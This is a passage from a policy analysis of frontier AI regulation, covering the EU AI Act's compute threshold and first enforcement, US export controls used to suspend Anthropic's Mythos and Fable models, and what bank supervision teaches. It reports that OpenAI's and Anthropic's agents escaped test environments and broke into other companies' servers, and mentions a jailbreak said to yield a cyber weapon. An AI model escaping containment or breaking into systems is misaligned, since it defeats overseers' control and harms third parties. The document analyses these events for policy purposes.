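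American export controls on powerful computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, so officials raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then, buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which made any limit on a single machine nearly pointless. The government kept this way of measuring computers until 2006.

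The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in a different way. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and wrote detailed rules for them, but the industry moved to other products. The Act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive, so in 1999 a federal appeals court held that an early MP3 player, which copied music from a hard drive, was outside the law.

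The institute would still let legislators use proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60. It recommends that laws state their purpose, that officials regularly check whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and that they have a quick way to change the proxy. American officials have sometimes updated rules this way. They restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits. A year later, the Commerce Department restricted the redesigned chips too, with less than a week's notice.

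By these standards, the European threshold is fairly well designed. The EU's AI Act classifies models by dangerous capability and presumes that capability from compute, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone. California's annual review can only recommend a new definition. If the European Commission used its power to designate smaller models, the European threshold could be badly out of date and still help identify the largest ones.

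### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first serious test, soon after its powers took effect, was dealing with the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Drawing on a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, which it judged insufficient. The office then used its new power to demand information.

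Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests for information had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. A disclosure law like SB 53 gives officials no comparable way to follow up when a company's first answer lacks detail.

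On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations might open in December or be delayed until January, and that officials had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

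By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August and a fair investigation must give companies time to answer. But the delay suggests that written rules may fall behind AI mainly because officials apply them slowly, even when the rules are broad enough to cover a new problem.

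### Whether the act covers a company's own tests

The investigations may fail for a more basic reason. Article 2 exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers quoted in October doubted that the act applied. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiries raise the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment.

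The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's servers has reached the real world, but its escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a developer's duties last for a model's whole life, starting with the large initial training run. On that view, a company that sells a model in Europe must still assess the model's risks when its own researchers run tests. Similarly, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

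It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that no customer has used. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", and argues that unreleased models may still fall under the act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this. It counts a model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. It exempts purely internal uses, unless the model poses systemic risk.

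However, the act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use in the Union. A model that only OpenAI's researchers in California had used might therefore fall outside the act, unless it also helped to run a service for European customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) identify such ambiguity about scope as one of three gaps in European and American frontier AI rules. They also note that the wording of the Code of Practice largely determines whether its signatories' internal models face oversight. OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing, because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

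This dispute may be a more serious case of misspecification than the compute threshold. Product-safety law uses the moment of sale as a proxy for when a product can start to hurt people. That works well for toasters, but an AI agent can attack a stranger's computer before its developer has decided whether to sell it. The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, but only Parliament and the member states can rewrite the exemptions or the definition of the market.

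### What compliance costs

Critics also argue that Europe's rules create expensive paperwork and delay access to new products. In the best-known estimate, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers whose earlier work supplied some of the figures replied that the estimate treated a theoretical maximum as typical. Both sides were discussing the original proposal, which lacked the later chapter on general-purpose models, so the dispute is little help in estimating what that chapter costs.

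The EU has since admitted that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". It blamed missing standards and the late arrival of national authorities, problems that mainly concerned high-risk systems. This is good evidence that imposing rules on companies before the detailed standards exist wastes money. It is weaker evidence against the rules for general-purpose AI, which have a finished code of practice and a single regulator.

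Some AI products have launched late in Europe, but laws other than the EU's AI Act explain most of the well-known delays. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple held back AI features for the iPhone in 2024 and blamed EU competition law. Meta kept some models that handle images out of Europe the same year, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The companies may also have been cautious about the coming rules, but outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered.

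For a large developer, delay probably costs more than paperwork. Suppose it expects a new model to earn €2 billion a year in Europe. Fifty compliance staff at €300,000 each would cost €15 million a year, while a four-week delay would put off about €150 million of sales. Since the act doesn't require approval before release, such a delay would usually come from the company's uncertainty about what the Commission wants. Clearer guidance would reduce that cost without weakening any safeguard.

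To measure the effect of the rules fairly, researchers would need to compare European and American release dates for the same models, before and after August 2025, and ask companies which law caused each gap. They would also need to estimate the harm from any accidents the rules prevented, which is much harder.

### How a statute can adapt

Defenders of the act reply that its authors expected technology to change and put different kinds of requirement in different documents.

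| Document | What it contains | Who can change it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Broad duties, such as reducing systemic risk | Parliament and the member states | Binding |
| Delegated acts | Updates to the compute threshold and benchmarks | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Binding |
| Designation decisions | The classification of one model | The Commission | Binding on that model's developer |
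| Code of Practice | Methods for meeting the broad duties | Its drafters, with the Commission judging whether it is adequate | Voluntary |
| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of unclear terms | The Commission | Not binding, but they guide enforcement |

This resembles the advice in *From Principles to Rules* to start with broad duties and close oversight. If researchers discover a better way to contain agents, the experts can add it to the code without changing the legal duty to reduce systemic risk. But the code is voluntary, although it is the easiest place to put technical detail. A company that rejects the new method can still argue that its own approach is adequate, and the Commission then needs people who can judge whether it is. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent technical experts, but leaves their funding to the EU's ordinary budget process.

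Uuk, in *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, makes the strongest historical case that written rules can keep pace with AI. Legislators responded to ChatGPT by adding a new regime to the act during the negotiations, though critics often cite ChatGPT as proof that the act was obsolete before it passed. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, accepts that the real test is enforcement. The example also shows the limits of adaptation, because the EU happened to be writing the law when the technology changed and would otherwise have had to start again.

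The EU can amend an existing law fairly quickly when enough governments want to. The Omnibus took just over eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. But much of it gave companies more time or lighter duties, and they would probably put up more resistance to a proposal to regulate laboratories' internal testing.

Too much flexibility also causes problems. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes the law less stable. A developer planning a model two years ahead wants to know which duties will apply when it is ready. The Commission could help by announcing changes to the code or the threshold well in advance and reserving sudden changes for urgent dangers.

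### What the first cases would show

If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, how the cases end will matter more than the size of any fine. The companies could promise better containment and monitoring, and the Commission could make those promises binding within a few months. That would be good evidence that a broad duty can cover a danger its drafters didn't foresee, though the evidence would be weaker if the promises only repeated what the companies had already done after the summer.

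The Commission might instead fine a company only for incomplete or misleading answers. This would make its demands for information more credible in later inquiries, but it would not settle whether the companies' safeguards had been adequate. If the Commission dropped the cases because of the research exemptions, Parliament and the member states would know which part of the act to amend.

A contested fine could take much longer to settle. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024. An equally long legal fight over internal testing would leave developers unsure of their duties well into the 2030s.

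## Whether voluntary model review in the United States became licensing

In June 2026, American officials used a law that Congress had written for exports to force Anthropic to take its newest model off the market three days after its launch. Ten days before they did so, President Trump had signed an order that described government review of new models as voluntary.

### From Mythos to the June order

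On 7 April Anthropic disclosed a model called Mythos and declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model could find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands. Software companies could use such a model to repair flaws before criminals found them, but they needed access to it first.

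Some officials wanted compulsory review. According to an article in Just Security, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Trump was more cautious, and in May he withdrew a draft order hours before its signing ceremony because he worried it would slow American companies competing with China. An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition when officials cut the period to 30 days.

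Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a three-step process.

1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
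3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though many press accounts treat it as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners' exclusive access may last. A developer kept waiting couldn't sue under the order, because section 5 rules out any enforceable rights.

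The disclaimer about licensing also applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. An agency with another legal power to stop a release could therefore use it without breaching the order.

### Whom the June controls barred

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. It didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check its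 users' nationality in real time. This is why some accounts describe the letter as a ban on foreigners and others as a worldwide shutdown.

The two sides gave very different reasons for the order. Rozenshtein (2026) reports Sacks's account of the government's case in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a company both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

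Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

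Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. That makes the warning credible but doesn't show how serious the flaw was. The letter contained no specifics, and outsiders still can't tell whether the order prevented serious attacks or merely interrupted a useful service.

### How export law reached an AI model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The bureau can require a company to get a licence for a particular transaction, effective immediately, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein,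 they had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send it a question over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, and finds several problems with it:

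- A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. The bureau has said that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.
- The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.
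- The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from everywhere.

The government has two plausible replies. First, access may eventually reveal much of what a model can do, because a rival can use distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Second, export law counts information needed to develop controlled items as technology. If an answer from Fable helped someone build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be an export, even if access to the model is not. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole and didn't mention particular kinds of answer.

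Rozenshtein called the authority "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay describes it as novel and uncertain. The essay's view is more convincing for ordinary users, because in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered it. The government's authority over the weights themselves is much stronger.

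*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published on 8 June, four days before the letter, argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. The Commerce Department then named a statute, so the dispute is now about whether that statute covers what the department did.

### What Anthropic could do about the order

Anthropic had four options, three of them slow. It could have applied for an export licence, but agencies normally have up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it upward. It could probably also have appealed to the under secretary who runs the bureau, who reports to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the letter. The control would have stayed in force during an appeal unless the under secretary agreed to suspend it.

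Anthropic could also have sued. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company couldn't simply have argued that the order was arbitrary. It would have had to show that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Disobeying the order during the case would have been risky, since a wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

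Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) summarises the company's claim that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. No judge ruled on whether the order was legal, and the government can use the same legal theory again.

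### The return of Fable and the launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

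Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "a license is no longer required" to export either model. Anthropic had promised in return, among other things, to look for and deal with security problems proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic also said it would give the government earlier access to future models for testing. Access returned on 1 July. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

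Anthropic's customers had lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, while OpenAI's broad launch was delayed by about 12 days. Neither company had gone through the process in the June order, because officials were still designing it. The Commerce Department, which acted against Anthropic, had only a consultative role in that process.

### The seven-page framework

An official said in early August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group also wants the names of the participating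 companies and the legal basis for the scheme, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The government agreed in September to look for some of these records. On 30 October it withheld all of them, but the index it had to provide is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

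| Record | Date | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 pages | National security; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; confidential business information |

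The messages began the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. This suggests that developers submit customer lists and officials tell them which customers may get the model first. The messages could also record choices that both sides made together, as the order envisages. The government cited only the draft order, which it wrote before Trump signed anything, as the legal authority for the scheme.

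Seven pages can't hold much technical detail, but they might specify who decides when a model may go on sale, which is the most important thing outsiders don't know.

### Voluntary review, hidden licensing or emergency power

The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and that the export controls were a separate response to a specific danger. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Some evidence supports the administration's position. The order's text is clearly voluntary, the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. The Center for American Progress calls the controls a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. They do contradict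 its spirit, but the text did not change other agencies' powers.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who also proposed a system of private certification, argues instead that the June order really created a compulsory approval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball writes that nobody knows what a developer has to do to get approved, including the administration, which doesn't seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

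The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees that this is licensing in practice but worries less about the power itself than about how officials might use it. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It would require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto. Without these safeguards, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

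These examples are hypothetical, but the administration's history with Anthropic makes them harder to dismiss. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the June controls.

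On the other hand, the warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and OpenAI soon had to hold back a model too. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the GPT-5.6 delay as answering whether the government was singling Anthropic out. The delay is only a partial answer, because Anthropic got a legal order and OpenAI got a request. The security concern was probably genuine, but the feud may have affected how officials acted on it.

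The June letter was clearly licensing, because it required a licence for foreign use of two named models. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because no known rule stopped OpenAI from releasing it, but the company waited until officials agreed. Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the review has amounted to licensing since August, because the document that would settle the question is secret.

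### How a request becomes an order

One use of a legal power can make many later requests hard to refuse. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $100 million and an export order would cost it $1 billion. A developer that cares only about money should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a one in ten chance of such an order. Before 12 June, hardly any developer would have put the chance that high. Two weeks later, OpenAI had reason to, because it had just seen its main rival lose both of its best models.

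The figures are invented, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to give defenders a head start. But the example shows how the government could control most releases while almost never issuing an order. Bank supervisors' informal warnings work the same way, but a statute gives those supervisors their authority.

The division of powers under the June order looks very different from what happened:

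| Power | Under the June order | In June and July |
|---|---|---|
| To see | Government testers, if a developer offers its model | Government testers, with a warning from another company |
| To judge | The NSA's director, but only on whether a model is "covered" | Officials, by standards they didn't publish |
| To command | Nobody | The Commerce Department, through export law; a request was enough for OpenAI |
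| To punish | Nobody | The courts, if a company broke export law |

Oversight without statutory powers therefore remained only oversight until officials saw something that alarmed them and a company refused their request. The officials then looked for another law that would let them act. This is one episode, under an administration that uses its powers unusually aggressively. But any American government has export controls, large contracts and many investigators, so its requests to American companies are seldom purely voluntary. Britain's testers lack this leverage over a developer in California and might have had to accept the refusal.

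On 16 June, the Brennan Center asked who has the final say if testers and a developer still disagree after 30 days. Formally, the developer does. The center also doubted that the agencies could finish their tests in time, because the administration had cut a third of the staff of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials who run out of time may be tempted to ask for more, and after what happened in June, a developer will probably agree.

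### Whether improvising was worth it for the speed

Defenders of the June controls can point to their speed. American officials stopped a model three days after its launch. In December, the European Commission was still assessing replies about the summer's break-ins, despite having a statute and a specialised office. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. A disclosure law like SB 53 probably wouldn't even have required Anthropic to report the jailbreak.

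This is the best argument for improvising, but it is weaker than it seems because the speed came from a statute, the 2018 export law. Congress could put an equally fast power into a law about AI. Under the 72-hour emergency order that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, officials could have acted just as quickly, but to keep the order in force they would have had to go to a judge by the following Monday, in a closed hearing if necessary.

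Export law was also badly suited to the danger. The letter barred only foreigners, so a company that checked its users' nationality could have kept selling Fable to all Americans, including criminals. The order worked as a general shutdown because Anthropic had no system for checking nationality. It also locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom, as Rozenshtein notes, might have been the right people to fix the flaw. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the government thought they should have it early. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure. A better law might have let them restrict only the model's hacking abilities, or only new customers.

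### What published rules would have changed

With a published rule, Anthropic would have known before the launch how well its safeguards had to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over a narrow one would halt nearly all new releases. A rule could have distinguished a narrow jailbreak from one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The two sides would still have disagreed about which kind this was, but they would have known what they had to prove.

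By late June, both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify its review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry even wanted the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. The White House's stalled plan for a FINRA-style regulator was partly a response to such complaints from the industry.

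Other companies have more to lose from secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies have read the framework while officials largely left out open-source developers. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose terms only its rivals know. Stan also reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Allen describes it as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code. If so, the framework excludes openly published models, which nobody can recall after a mistake.

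There is an argument for keeping part of the scheme secret, because a published list of hacking tests would show foreign governments what American officials worry about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. That is a reason to withhold the tests and results, but it is not a reason to hide who makes the decision, how long officials may take and how a company can appeal. A law could make those rules public and classify the tests. The MONITOR Act would at least openly require approval.

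### What would settle the question

Publishing the framework would help most if it showed whether a developer can go ahead on the 31st day despite the government's objection. The scheme is voluntary on paper if the developer can, but it is in effect licensing if the developer needs further clearance. Even a reassuring text wouldn't establish how officials behave, since the June order was also reassuring.

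In the Protect Democracy case, a judge may decide whether the government can withhold the records, but not whether the review scheme is lawful. A ruling on the export controls would matter more. If judges held that using a model over the internet isn't an export, the government would lose its most convenient threat and would probably have to ask Congress for a replacement. If they upheld the controls, the Commerce Department could require a licence for foreign access to almost any frontier model. A court could rule on the controls only if there were a new order and a plaintiff who continued the case after that order ended.

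Refusing a request would best test the administration's claim that review is voluntary. Anthropic reportedly refused one in June and received an export order. If another developer refused and released its model without consequences, the claim would be much more believable. But the developers most likely to refuse are those with a harmless model or allies in the White House, so a single tolerated refusal could also be a sign of favouritism.

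## What banking shows about rules and supervisors together

American bank supervisors have long had the mix of access, discretion and statutory power that some people want AI supervisors to have. Economists have decades of records showing how bank supervisors use it.

### How rules and examiners divide the work

The written rules mainly concern capital and liquidity. Capital is the part of a bank's funding from its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital can lose $8 billion before it owes more than it owns. Liquidity is the cash, or assets the bank can quickly sell for cash, available to repay depositors who want their money. Banks calculate and report both, so officials can spot a breach without judging the managers.

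Examiners judge what the numbers don't measure, such as whether the board understands the bank's risks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shares this work with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and state agencies. According to the Federal Reserve, examiners give each bank confidential ratings from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six subjects, including management, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, plus an overall rating. Each bank with more than $100 billion in assets has a dedicated team that monitors it all year and takes part in "horizontal" reviews, which compare similar banks.

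Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, describe how examiners can escalate a problem:

1. They issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that the bank must correct, usually by a set date. Urgent findings require immediate attention.
2. They draw up a memorandum of understanding, which is still an informal measure.
3. They issue a public order or a fine.

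A bank that doesn't fix its problems may also face limits on growth, dividends and mergers.

### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Examiners spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing heavily supervised banks with others would mislead. Hirtle and her co-authors, all economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district's office concentrates on its own largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion of assets and the largest in New York's had $2.6 trillion, so a $26 billion bank could expect much more attention in St. Louis than in New York.

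Records of examiners' hours from 2006 to 2014 confirmed this. The top five or so banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched these banks with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower there. The share of bad loans was roughly 15 to 25% lower at the closely supervised banks. A 20% increase in hours went with a 9 to 10% fall in earnings volatility, which protected a bank about as well as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. Profits were no lower, and growth was not significantly slower.

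Being a district's leading bank might make a bank safer for reasons other than closer supervision, such as loyal local customers, and the study can't fully rule this out. It also doesn't show what the examiners did that helped. The comparison leaves out the very largest banks because they had no match, which limits its relevance to AI policy, since the leading developers resemble those banks more than the regional ones. Still, Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, summarises several studies with different methods that also find lower risk at closely supervised banks, and together this is good evidence that supervision adds something to rules.

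### The same rules under two sets of examiners

State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks. The law fixes the rotation, so neither side can choose which banks it sees. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used it to compare how two sets of officials judged the same bank under the same rules. Their sample covered banks with less than $10 billion of assets from 1996 to 2010, on a cycle of 12 or 18 months, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

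Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners then undid some of those downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Lenient states had more bank failures. In a 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks were more likely to fall into severe distress later if their state had treated them more leniently.

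A statute that gives officials discretion therefore leaves a lot undecided. All three main AI bills in Congress would let stronger state laws stand, so a developer might one day answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, who would probably disagree often. California's officials might be lenient with companies that bring the state jobs and tax revenue, though federal officials have reasons to protect American AI companies too.

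### Whether investors watch better than officials

*Bank Regulation and Supervision: What Works Best?* (2004), by James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine, drew on a survey of banking rules in 107 countries and reached a more sceptical view of official power. Banking systems tended to do better where the law forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave private investors the ability and incentive to discipline them. The study found no such benefit from strong official powers. The economists called their results tentative but warned against relying too heavily on direct government supervision.

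This kind of comparison can't easily separate cause from effect, because a country may strengthen its supervisors after its banks get into trouble. The survey also recorded the powers officials had on paper, which they may seldom use. Hirtle and Kovner reviewed later research and concluded that disclosure informs investors, but that its effect is hard to separate from that of changes in rules and supervision.

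Applying the result to AI raises another problem. People who lend to a bank lose money if it fails, so they have a reason to read its accounts. An AI accident may mostly hurt people who have no money in the AI company and so can't put pressure on it by selling shares or calling in loans.

### How Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 findings open

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion of assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. If new ten-year bonds pay 4%, an old one paying 1.5% is worth only about 80% of its face value. The bank doesn't realize that loss unless it has to sell. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit, so its customers had good reason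 to withdraw their money quickly at the first sign of trouble.

In 2022 interest rates rose sharply and deposits at Silicon Valley Bank began to shrink. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

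The Federal Reserve published a review of its own role that April. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses for a long time.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no formal finding |
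| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered a "deficient" rating for governance, but decided they lacked enough support for it |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's ratings, for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
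| February 2023 | Briefed the Federal Reserve Board, naming the bank as a large firm with significant risks |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting a memorandum of understanding when the bank failed |

The bank collapsed sixteen months after the first liquidity findings. Officials spent more than seven of those months on the memorandum, only an informal measure, and never delivered it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, supervisors had agreed in January 2023 on a further downgrade for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished it.

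Supervisors were slow to act for several reasons. A new, larger team took over supervision of the bank in 2021, inherited a satisfactory rating and hesitated to overturn it within months. Regional supervisors usually sought agreement with the Board's staff in Washington before changing a rating. Staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned memorandum about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

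These bank supervisors had nearly every power that advocates of AI supervision ask for, but they kept gathering evidence instead of acting. Their failure differs from that of a testing institute that can't act because it has no legal powers. Congress can give an AI supervisor the same powers the bank supervisors had without making it any more likely to use them.

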